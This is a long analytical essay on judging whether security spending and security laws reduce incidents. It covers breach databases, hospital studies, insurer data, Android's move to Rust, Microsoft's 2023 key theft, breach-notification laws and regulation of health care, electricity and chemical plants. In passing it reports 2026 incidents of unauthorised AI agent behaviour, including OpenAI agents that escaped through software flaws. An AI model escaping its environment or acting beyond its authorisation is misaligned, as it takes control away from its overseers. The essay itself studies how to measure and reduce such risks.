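The company recorded 20 per cent more incidents because it detected a larger share of them, even though the true number had fallen by 40 per cent, to 60. Its records alone would therefore suggest that its security had got worse. Recorded incidents would have fallen only if the company had noticed fewer than two-thirds of the 60. A company that cut its monitoring could also record fewer incidents without preventing any.

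The number of breaches recorded in databases could have risen even if the risk had stayed the same, because reporting has changed. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, explain that the main breach databases draw on press reports and on notices that state laws require. US states introduced those laws at different times, from California in 2002 to Alabama and South Dakota in 2018, and the press has paid more attention to breaches over the years.

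Avanzi and colleagues instead used the notices that companies sent to the attorneys general of eight states, where the reporting rules had been more consistent. They found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. Companies were also taking longer to report, so counts for the latest months are too low until the late notices arrive. These notices are better evidence of a trend than the older databases, but they don't show how many breaches there would have been if companies had spent less on security.

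An incident rate also needs a denominator. If a developer has three agent incidents in 1,000 test runs one year and six in 4,000 the next, the rate has halved even though the number of incidents has doubled. The 30 or so reports of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026 therefore can't show whether agents were becoming safer unless someone counts the tasks agents carried out. Governments have the same difficulty with cybersecurity in general. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), policymakers can't describe how secure computer systems are or compare the policies meant to protect them.

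The number of incidents a company records can depend heavily on its size. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites a study of web hosting companies. The number of internet addresses and domains that each company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, such as fraudulent sites on its servers. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. A fast-growing AI developer may likewise record more incidents each year even as its security improves.

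Selection effects can make a security measure look better than it is. Multi-factor authentication, which asks a user for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, helps keep intruders out but does not restore files they have locked. Yet in one industry study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. This is probably because firms careful enough to use it had also prepared better for recovery.

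Simple comparisons can also understate the benefit of security. Banks, for example, spend heavily on it but still have many incidents because criminals want their money. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, a review of research on the harm from cyber incidents, showed that such comparisons can link higher security spending, or even installing software updates, with more break-ins. When researchers accounted for each organisation's exposure and the threat it faced, security helped explain which organisations attackers broke into.

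Woods and Böhme also asked which security measures reduce harm, and concluded that the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". Their conclusion concerned academic studies, most of which relied on the limited number of incidents that become public. In 2021, then, a security chief had no reliable body of results to justify choosing one measure over another, although the measures may still have worked.

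### Hospitals that bought more security technology

American hospitals are unusually good subjects for this research because they must disclose breaches and an industry database records which security technologies they use. Two large studies used that database and reached different conclusions.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security investments that healthcare organisations made before a breach with those they made in response to one. They used data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009 to model how long each went without a security failure. Proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson added that proactive investments were also more cost-effective once he and Kwon counted the costs of disclosing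 breaches and running security programmes.

Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments had more effect when hospitals made them voluntarily than when they made them under outside pressure, such as a legal requirement. This supports the argument that managers who invest by choice are more likely to pick measures that suit their systems and to make them work.

But both findings could partly be selection effects, because hospitals were not assigned to these groups at random. A hospital that invests reactively has already had a breach, and the weakness that caused it may remain. Managers who invest before anyone makes them may also run their hospitals better in other ways. Even taken at face value, the second finding means that outside pressure weakened the benefit of proactive spending, not that hospitals would have been safer if they had spent nothing.

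Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more hospitals for longer. Their sample grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, about 80 per cent of the country's hospitals, and they matched it with 938 breaches. They measured each hospital's investment by counting the security technologies it used, such as antivirus software, firewalls, encryption, fingerprint scanners and intrusion detection systems.

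Hospitals with more technology had more breaches, contrary to the researchers' expectations. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach. The association appeared to strengthen slightly over time, though this could have been due to chance.

#### Symbolic and substantive adoption

Angst and colleagues explained this by distinguishing symbolic from substantive adopters of technology. A symbolic adopter installs it mainly to look responsible to regulators and others, while its staff carry on much as before. They compare this to a house with a burglar-alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. A substantive adopter trains its staff and builds the technology into their daily work.

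The researchers could not observe this difference directly, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the nine years. They then looked at which hospitals were in each group. In the group they called symbolic, more technology was associated with a rising chance of a breach. In the other, the chance levelled off after 2006. The gap between the groups' predicted chances of a breach widened from 1.5 percentage points in 2006 to 38 points in 2013.

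Hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or religiously affiliated were more likely to be in the symbolic group. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters, although the researchers had expected them to be in the symbolic group because of their other priorities.

The study is weak evidence that neglected software caused the breaches, though some hospitals plausibly do buy software and neglect it. The model assigned hospitals to the symbolic group based on the pattern of their breaches, and nobody checked whether their staff were using the technology. The group must also have been small, at most about one hospital in 18 if the 38-point gap is right, because only about 2 per cent of hospitals reported a breach in 2013.

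Even among the substantive adopters, hospitals with more technology had higher odds of a breach in 2005, so symbolic adoption does not explain the surprising overall result either. Substantive adopters did better only in that the odds did not clearly worsen afterwards. Angst and colleagues accept that substantive adoption seemed to prevent further losses rather than improve security.

Better detection may explain part of the result, since some of the technologies the researchers counted are designed to find intruders. Exposure may explain more of it, since large hospitals hold more patient records and can afford more technology. The researchers used size to predict which group a hospital belonged to, but they did not adjust the link between technology and breaches for it. Their results hardly changed when they tested whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy technology. They also suggest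 that hackers may seek out hospitals that advertise their security.

Angst and colleagues also measured investment crudely. They counted a firewall the same as an encryption system, and a technology used in one department the same as one used throughout the hospital. Their data don't fully support the title of the University of Notre Dame's summary of the study, *Greater IT Security Does Not Equal Fewer Cyberattacks for Hospitals* (2018), because they counted reported breaches and could not tell how many attacks the technology had stopped.

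The two studies even disagree on how many hospitals had breaches. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one, while Angst and colleagues counted 515 using the same databases. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains shared an index of patients. Their yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, which is too erratic to reflect changes in hospitals' security.

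I would be wrong to treat either study as a test of security spending in general.

Neither one recorded how much a hospital spent or how well its staff used what it bought. An earlier study of 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), found that security resources affected data protection and compliance differently, so a hospital can improve one without improving the other as much.

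### Which measures go with fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour had more evidence than Woods and Böhme because they included research by insurers, brokers and security companies, which can see incidents that never become public. They reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Each compared the security measures of real organisations with what happened to those organisations. The studies used different methods, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top rather than averaging the results.

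Reducing the attack surface came first. The attack surface is everything in a company's systems that an attacker could reach, such as a server that accepts connections from the internet. A company can shrink it by switching off services it doesn't need, closing unused network connections and simplifying its systems. This is often called hardening.

Fast patching came second. In claims data from the insurer Coalition, customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supported or patched were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

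The broker Marsh compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. The table shows, for each security measure, how many times more likely a claim was among firms without it than among firms with it.

| Security measure | Relative likelihood of a claim without it |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
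| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

These figures probably overstate what some of the measures do. Marsh analyzed each measure separately, so a firm that hardened its systems and also trained its staff would make both measures look effective. The firms also described their own security, and "hardening" could mean many things.

#### Why multi-factor authentication protects accounts better than firms

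Multi-factor authentication had the weakest result of the 11 measures Marsh tested. Firms that used it were about 31 per cent less likely to make a claim. Yet Microsoft's researchers found that it cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99 per cent, and a study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

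Both results could be right. If a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can try the other ten. Attackers can also get in through an unpatched server without logging in to anyone's account. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies apply the measure inconsistently, and that Marsh's clients may be large firms with more capable attackers.

In the ransomware study, firms with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than firms without them. But firms that could recover their data paid in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for those that could not. Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has one.

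#### How far to trust the industry data

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell, and the industry reports did not go through normal academic peer review. Microsoft and Google studied protections for their own accounts and would have had little reason to publish a poor result. Insurers and brokers have less of a financial stake in any one security product, but their reports often leave out details of their methods. Woods and Seymour declared no conflict of interest.

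The highest-ranked measures are hard to sell, since an IT team can close unused connections and install patches by following free public advice. That makes commercial bias in the ranking less likely, although an insurer also benefits if its customers do this work. A more serious problem is that patching and the attack surface may rank highly partly because they are easy to measure. Researchers can scan a company's public servers from outside, but they need its cooperation to study its internal defences.

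Few of the studies could establish cause and effect. The statistical link is more convincing for hardening and patching than it would be for a measure with no obvious mechanism, because an attacker can't use a service that is switched off or a flaw that the company has fixed.

Some of the useful spending was public. US agencies fund a catalogue of software flaws and a centre that helps companies coordinate patches, and they publish a list of flaws that attackers are already using. The list is useful because about 95 per cent of known flaws are never exploited, so a company that tried to fix everything at once would waste much of its effort. Woods and Seymour think this public spending may partly explain why patching works so well. It also gives some support to Nevo's argument for public money, though a shared list costs far less than the secure data centres he has in mind.

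### Fewer flaws in Android

Companies can also spend money on writing software with fewer flaws. Google has done this with Android, its phone operating system, by writing more of the new code in the programming language Rust.

Much of Android is written in C and C++, older languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. An attacker can use such a mistake, known as a memory-safety flaw, to take control of a device. The rules of the Rust language prevent most of these mistakes. Google concentrated on new code and did not try to rewrite all its existing code.

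Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of Android's security flaws for the first time. The fall in the number is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in the share, because the share would also drop if engineers found more flaws of other kinds.

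Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google fixed before release, in about five million lines. With only one flaw, the true rate could easily be several times higher, but it would still be far below the rate for the older code. A stronger objection to the comparison is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

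The single flaw also supports having more than one defence. It was in a program that reads image files, and Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have prevented anyone from exploiting it. The allocator also turned the mistake into a visible crash, which helped engineers find it.

Rust also seems to have saved Google's engineers time. Changes in Rust spent about 25 per cent less time in review than changes in C++, and engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. If the savings are real, a company could want this kind of security even if it ignored the harm to outsiders.

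Google counted flaws in its software, not phones that someone had broken into, so none of these figures is an incident rate. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and can switch to another kind, or to a stolen password, when memory-safety flaws become scarce. Removing one flaw that a spy agency was using could prevent more incidents than removing 170 that nobody would have exploited. Having far fewer dangerous flaws probably makes attacks harder, but the Android data don't show by how much.

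Safer code might have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped through software flaws, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's accidental internet connection.

### Microsoft's old signing key

Microsoft's history shows the risk of judging a company by its past security work. In January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, told staff in a memo to put security ahead of new features. The company trained its developers and made security checks a regular part of writing software. Two decades later, it had an intrusion that better upkeep could have prevented.

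In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. The key let them forge that confirmation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes several failures that made the intrusion possible. Microsoft had created the key the attackers used in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had paused manual replacement of old keys before finishing an automatic system. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open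 the email of governments and companies.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found that other cloud companies had security measures that Microsoft lacked, and blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. Competitors' use of these measures shows that they were practical at the time, so the Board's conclusion rests on more than hindsight. However, Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key, so nobody can be sure which measure would have stopped the theft.

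The discovery of the intrusion is an example of a detection effect. Staff at the State Department noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June, and the next day they received several warnings from an alert they had written themselves. The alert used a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. British victims did not have this log. If the State Department had bought the cheaper service, it would have had less evidence to act on, the hackers might have gone on reading its email, and the official count of incidents might have been lower.

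Microsoft cancelled the key, fixed the flaw and improved its monitoring within weeks. In January 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for a different state had got into its corporate email, source code and internal systems. The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and that the company consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. It also wanted cloud companies to provide basic logs for free. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* noted that the Board had no regulatory powers, so its recommendations were not binding.

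In May 2024 Microsoft expanded the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it had started the previous November. It told staff to put security first, as it had in the 2002 memo. The need to repeat this instruction suggests that such a priority can fade when managers stop enforcing it, though one company's history can't show how often this happens.

### The kind of spending that works

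The evidence is strongest for spending on staff who reduce what attackers can reach and fix known flaws quickly. This work never ends, because engineers keep adding servers and researchers keep finding flaws. A company that pays for one big clean-up and then moves its engineers elsewhere will gradually lose the benefit. Microsoft's key, for example, was safe enough when it was new but became a danger because nobody replaced it.

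In 2026, Anthropic cut standing access to weights and blocked outgoing traffic, both of which reduce the attack surface. It also temporarily halted most new features, which resembles what the Board suggested to Microsoft. Whether the gains last will depend partly on how many of the 150 engineers it moved, or their replacements, keep doing the work.

There is good evidence that spending on safer design reduces flaws, and weaker evidence that it reduces incidents. The benefits take years to appear, but safer design needs less upkeep because engineers have fewer flaws to patch. It suits companies that write a lot of their own software, as frontier developers do.

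Buying more security products has the least supporting evidence. The hospital studies are too flawed to show that extra products do harm, but they give no reason to think that more products mean fewer breaches. A company may benefit more from extending an existing measure to accounts, servers and tests it does not yet cover, as OpenAI did with its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

Monitoring is worth paying for even though it can increase the number of recorded incidents. It ranked in the upper half of the measures Marsh tested, and the State Department's monitoring detected an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. But managers who judge a monitoring team by the number of recorded incidents will punish it for detecting them. They would do better to stage mock attacks, so that they know exactly how many occurred, and measure how long the team takes to notice them.

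## Whether security laws lower incident rates

A security law can prevent incidents only if companies respond to it and their response works. After a hospital security law passes, researchers might measure spending on security, compliance (how many hospitals pass an inspection), incidents (how many have a break-in) or harm (how many patients suffer fraud). Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next. For instance, a hospital can comply by buying software that its staff then neglect. A law can also reduce harm without preventing any break-ins, for example by requiring hospitals to warn patients in time to protect their accounts.

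### Laws that require companies to disclose breaches

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every other state had one. These laws require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost or stolen. Legislators hoped this would let people close accounts or freeze their credit, which stops a thief from taking out loans in their name. They also hoped companies would protect data better to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying people.

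*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measures the effect of these laws by counting identity theft rather than breaches. In a manuscript version, Romanosky and colleagues explain that the laws themselves would inflate a count of breaches.

The researchers obtained the identity-theft complaints that people in all 50 states made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, and 45 had one by the end of 2009, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in states that had adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of any nationwide trend. The researchers also adjusted for income, unemployment, population, complaints about other kinds of fraud, and laws on access to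 credit reports.

The published article concludes that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. The manuscript puts the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent.

The manuscript's result did not depend on any single state or year. States with more identity theft had not adopted laws sooner, so the laws were probably not a reaction to a local peak that would have passed anyway. The laws might also have made people more likely to complain, which would hide part of the benefit, but the result held when the researchers used newspaper mentions of identity theft to adjust for public awareness.

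Other results in the manuscript are less encouraging. When the researchers used complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. In a test of timing, complaints were about 3 per cent lower a year after adoption, with no clear effect at 6 or 18 months. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. A draft that Romanosky and colleagues presented in 2008 had reported "no statistically significant effect", according to HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). The later versions used more years of data, which is a good reason for the result to change, but the effect seems close to the smallest that could be detected with these data.

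It is also unclear which kind of identity theft fell by 6 per cent. The abstract of the published article refers to identity theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints described in the manuscript covered all identity theft, including cases that began with a lost wallet. The abstract attributes at most 35 per cent of known cases to breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, and all complaints fell by 6.1 per cent, identity theft from breaches must have fallen by at least 17 per cent. That would be a large effect for a law that mainly requires companies to send letters, so the true effect may be nearer the lower end of the margin of error.

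The study measured harm imperfectly. About 248,000 of an estimated 8.9 million victims complained to the Commission in 2005. A fall in complaints could also mean either that companies had fewer breaches or that people protected themselves better after the same number of breaches.

#### A study that found no lasting effect

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, did count breaches, using records for 2005 to 2019 from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. They compared states in much the same way as the earlier study and found no change in the number of breaches or in the number of records each one exposed. This was true across different kinds of breach and law. Identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, which agrees with that study, but did not change significantly over the full 15 years.

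Vaaler and Greenwood call these estimates precise, meaning the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. Three problems make their result less conclusive than this precision suggests.

- **Reporting.** The Clearinghouse's database is among those that Avanzi and colleagues think may have grown because of the laws, which could hide a real fall in breaches.
- **National companies.** The laws apply according to where the customer lives, not where the company is. An Alabama retailer with customers in California had to notify those customers from 2003, 15 years before Alabama passed its own law. If the retailer improved its security in 2003, a comparison of Alabama before and after 2018 would miss the improvement.
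- **Dates.** Vaaler and Greenwood date Florida's law to 2014 and Texas's to 2009, whereas Romanosky and colleagues date both to 2005. If the earlier dates are right, Vaaler and Greenwood treated Florida as a state without a law for nine years when it had one. Mistakes of this kind make any effect look smaller.

The reporting problem affects the breach counts much more than the figures for identity theft, so something else must explain why the early benefit disappeared. Romanosky and colleagues had suggested that people may take the first letters seriously but stop reading them as more arrive.

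#### Which provisions seem to work

State breach notification laws differ in whom a company must tell, what counts as a breach and who can sue. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effect of each provision separately, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not. The weights make the mix match the state's identity-theft reports before adoption, and the estimated effect is the gap between the two afterward.

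| Provision | Approximate change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | Down 10% |
| The duty to notify covers encrypted data | Down 10% |
| Companies must notify the people affected | Down 3–5% |
| People can sue | Down 3–5% |
| Companies must give notice even when they judge the risk of harm to be low | Up 5% |

The basic duty to notify people has an effect close to the one in the 2011 article. Requiring companies to notify a regulator as well seems to do more. That is plausible, because a regulator, unlike a customer, sees all the notices in the state and can investigate companies that keep sending them. The Kansas City Fed (2016), a regional bank of the US central banking system, had suggested that notification laws might need oversight to make companies comply. But a state that requires notice to its attorney general may also have a more active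 attorney general, so some of the 10 per cent could come from that activity rather than from the notice requirement.

The increase in the last row of the table has two possible explanations. People who receive many letters about trivial breaches may ignore the one that matters, in which case the provision does harm. Or the letters may prompt people to check their accounts and find thefts they would otherwise have missed. The increase would then reflect better detection, which is perhaps a good thing.

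Kesari thinks the laws work mainly by helping people protect themselves, and that trying to punish companies by damaging their reputations may backfire. If so, the laws reduce harm more than they reduce incidents. His findings also suggest that the laws could be improved, since 17 of 54 US states and territories still did not require companies to notify the attorney general in 2021, by Avanzi and colleagues' count.

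#### Why companies may not fear the letters

Home Depot's sales did not clearly fall after its 2014 breach, which is a reason to doubt that fear of losing customers makes companies more careful and breaches rarer. The company doesn't seem to have expected a fall either. Hydari and colleagues note that in its press release it warned investors about the costs of lawsuits and repairs but not about losing customers.

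Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach-notification laws may be ineffective, but their study of one retailer is too little evidence for that. The laws could still work through lawsuits and the expense of notifying people, even if customers stay. Rahul Telang, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the 2011 article that found a fall in identity theft. The two results could both hold if the laws lead customers to protect their accounts but not to shop elsewhere.

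Many people do nothing after a breach. Romanosky and colleagues report that after a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, fewer than 10 per cent of 163,000 people accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees and later became a takeover target. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profit had risen by 47 per cent.

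Disclosure has changed behaviour in other industries. Romanosky and colleagues cite research by Jin and Leslie, who found that publishing restaurants' hygiene quality raised their inspection scores and reduced food-borne illness. Hygiene grades are based on inspections and diners can see them before choosing where to eat, whereas a breach letter arrives after the harm and doesn't tell the customer whether a competitor would have been safer. A law requiring inspectors' findings about companies' security to be published would be closer to the restaurant case, although attackers might read them too.

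### Laws that require safeguards

Other laws require companies to have security measures before anything goes wrong. In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared several of these laws, along with schemes imposed by industry bodies or government contracts. They found four elements that a scheme needs for companies to comply.

- **Leadership and institutional capacity.** Someone must run the scheme, with enough legal authority, staff and technical knowledge to do so.
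- **Security requirements.** Companies need to know what they must do or achieve.
- **Compliance verification.** Someone checks that they have done it, through audits, inspections, reports or automated scans.
- **Enforcement mechanisms.** Companies that fail face a penalty, lose a licence or contract, or see their failure made public.

The schemes with a weak element had lower compliance and more gaps in security. This finding comes from case studies, which can't be used to measure how much each element contributes, and compliance is easier to observe than prevented attacks. But the histories of health care, electricity and chemical plants show in some detail how a law can fall short.

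#### Health care and the lack of inspectors

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on health privacy, covers more than a million hospitals, doctors, insurers and related organisations. They must assess the risks to patients' data and protect it. Penalties can be severe, including prison for the worst offenders.

In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mostly on organisations' self-assessments. It rarely audited them formally unless someone had complained or reported a breach. When it began to audit a sample of organisations without waiting for a complaint, it found widespread non-compliance, according to Mitch and colleagues. Many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with its contractors.

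Some organisations probably didn't know they were failing. Small medical practices told government auditors that they struggled with the required risk assessment because they lacked security experts and found the rules complicated. A doctor with three employees may sign an inaccurate form in good faith. The department offers templates and an interactive tool to help. In many of the schemes Mitch and colleagues studied, auditors also act as advisers. Such advice may work, since Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and others in which firms improved their security after someone told them about their weaknesses.

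HIPAA's regulator has had fewer people to give that advice, because its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point it had only 60 investigators, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the regulator's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

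The audits show the effect of the shortage of investigators more clearly than the rise in breaches does. They measured compliance directly and found that, when hardly anyone checked, many organisations lacked basic protection despite a legal duty with heavy penalties. The rise in breaches is harder to attribute to the shortage, because health organisations were also moving their records onto computers during these years, which gave thieves more to steal, and a rise in reported incidents can partly reflect better detection.

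We therefore can't tell from HIPAA's record whether a well-enforced health privacy law would reduce breaches. Kwon and Johnson found that proactive security investments did less good when hospitals made them under outside pressure. This is a reason for caution, since an organisation that expects an inspection may buy whatever the inspector looks for.

#### Electricity and the power to penalise

The American electricity industry tried voluntary rules for about four decades. In 1965 a blackout that began in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The government recommended voluntary measures to make the grid more reliable, and the industry set up a body, now known as NERC, to oversee them.

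Electricity companies depend on each other because they share power when demand is high. If one company neglects its equipment or its security, it can endanger the whole network. Every company therefore benefits if its neighbours follow the rules, but saves money by ignoring them itself. Some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC could not force them to, so it asked Congress for legal backing. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let NERC penalise companies that broke its rules.

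NERC's request is good evidence of the limits of voluntary rules, because one would usually expect an industry's own body to defend self-regulation, and NERC had decades of experience with it. But the evidence is about compliance, and most of it concerns the reliability of the power supply in general. It doesn't show how many attacks the mandatory security standards have prevented.

Those standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), now cover the companies that generate and transmit power in bulk. The industry first wrote them, and federal regulators then approved them and made them binding. According to Mitch and colleagues, a 2019 government review found that the standards still did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. A company could therefore obey the law and still fall short of good practice, as critics of industry-written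 rules would expect.

#### Chemical plants and a law that expired

Congress had a stronger reason to regulate chemical plants than to regulate most businesses. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and if saboteurs release a tank of poisonous gas, the company bears only a small part of the damage. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals.

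The standards set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and protecting computer systems, and let each site decide how to meet them. A factory might put up a fence, but a university with one laboratory full of chemicals would do better to control who enters that building than to fence off its campus. Each site wrote a security plan, and the regulator decided whether it was good enough.

A rule that applies only above a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Here that could help, because a plant that keeps less poison on site is less dangerous. It would be worse if the company split the same quantity between two sites and had no security plan at either.

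The guidance that explains such goals still needs updating. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some companies told the reviewers it was no longer relevant to them. Attackers' methods change a great deal in a decade, so a plant that followed the guidance closely might have spent money on the wrong defences.

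The law's authority expired in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues report that CISA can no longer enforce the standards. Companies may keep the defences they have already built, but nobody can require them to replace worn-out equipment or protect a new site. The objection that companies can abandon voluntary commitments therefore also applies to some laws, since Congress can let a law lapse without deciding that it has failed. Supporters of regulation can reply that a company can drop a promise in a week, whereas the chemical law's expiry date was known in advance.

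This history describes how the government maintained the law. It does not measure incidents, harm, compliance or spending, and attacks on chemical plants are too rare for counts of them to be useful.

### Rare attacks and simulated ones

When successful attacks are rare, a decade without one is very weak evidence that a security law works. Suppose that, without a law, saboteurs would succeed against one of a country's chemical plants about once every 20 years. The country passes a law, and ten years go by without a successful attack. The chance of this would be 61 per cent if the law had no effect and 78 per cent if it had halved the risk. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only after about 60 years without a successful attack, which would have about a 5 per cent chance of happening if the law had no effect.

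Regulators of dangerous industries look for signs of weakness before disasters happen. The operator of an American nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must put certain safeguards in place, report events that could have compromised security, and regularly submit indicators of the plant's performance. The Commission then concentrates its inspections on operators whose problems are serious or keep recurring. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they give the regulator more to learn from. However, operators report on themselves, so few reported problems may only mean poor monitoring.

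The regulator can also stage a mock assault, in which a trained team tries to get past the guards. This measures the outcome that matters more directly than an audit of documents, because the guards have to stop the attackers. It also produces evidence faster. If guards at a country's plants defeated the attackers in all 20 exercises, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, but the regulator would have learned this in a few years rather than 60. A failed exercise also shows the operator what to repair before anyone gets hurt.

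Guards who know the date of an exercise may perform better than they would on an ordinary night, and the attacking team can only try methods its planners have thought of. So a high pass rate could mean that plants are secure or that the exercises are too easy. Regulators could learn more by making the exercises harder until some plants fail, then recording how much skill and equipment the attackers needed.

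### Deadlines for known flaws

A law can also set a deadline for a single task. In 2021 CISA listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting and directed federal agencies to patch them. The directive does not bind private companies.

A duty to fix listed flaws avoids several of the problems in health care and chemical regulation. Agencies work from the list, so a small office doesn't have to assess its own risks. CISA can add a flaw as soon as attackers begin to use it, without a new law. Scans can show whether an agency has patched its internet-facing servers, and scanning is much cheaper than sending an inspector.

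Comparing how quickly agencies and other organisations patch their systems would measure compliance, but agencies may have older computers or larger security teams than companies do, which could also affect how fast they patch. A fairer test would compare flaws on the list with similar flaws that are not on it. If agencies sped up after 2021 only for the listed flaws, and companies did not, the directive would be the likely cause.

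Faster patching should also reduce incidents, because unpatched flaws were associated with more claims in the insurance data that Woods and Seymour reviewed. But agencies might meet the deadline by taking staff away from other work, just as the developer in the Gordon-Loeb example met a patching rule by spending less on isolation. Woods and Seymour's conclusion that the quality of a measure matters more than its presence applies here too.

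### What the better-evidenced laws have in common

Mitch and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about which kind of scheme gives the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Their study therefore can't show that nuclear-style licensing, for example, prevents more attacks than the looser rules in health care. Nuclear plants may have fewer thefts than hospitals only because uranium is harder to sell than patient lists.

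The best evidence of an effect on harm is for breach-notification laws, because researchers could compare many states over many years, but the estimated effects are small and the studies disagree. For laws that require safeguards, the best evidence is about compliance, and it comes mostly from failures.

Across these bodies of evidence, laws seem to do more when an outside authority regularly receives information about companies' security and can act on it. Kesari estimates that notifying a regulator was associated with about twice as large a reduction in identity theft as notifying customers. Audits of health organisations found gaps that the organisations had not reported. NERC knew what electricity companies ought to do, but could not make them do it until Congress gave it the power to impose penalties.

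Experience in electricity and health care suggests that regulators need both information about companies' security and the power to act on it. Electricity regulators had the information but lacked the power. In health care, HIPAA's penalties included prison, but regulators lacked information, and many organisations still didn't have basic safeguards. This suggests that raising the maximum fine in a security law would do little by itself if companies did not expect an inspection. Of the state laws on frontier AI, Illinois's comes closest to giving regulators that information because it requires an annual audit, though the auditor would mostly be checking a plan that the developer wrote.

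Specific duties also help, because they are quicker to check. An understaffed regulator will get more from a short list of them, such as sending a notice or patching a listed flaw, than from a broad duty that it can't check. But someone has to keep the list up to date, which the government failed to do with its guidance for chemical plants.

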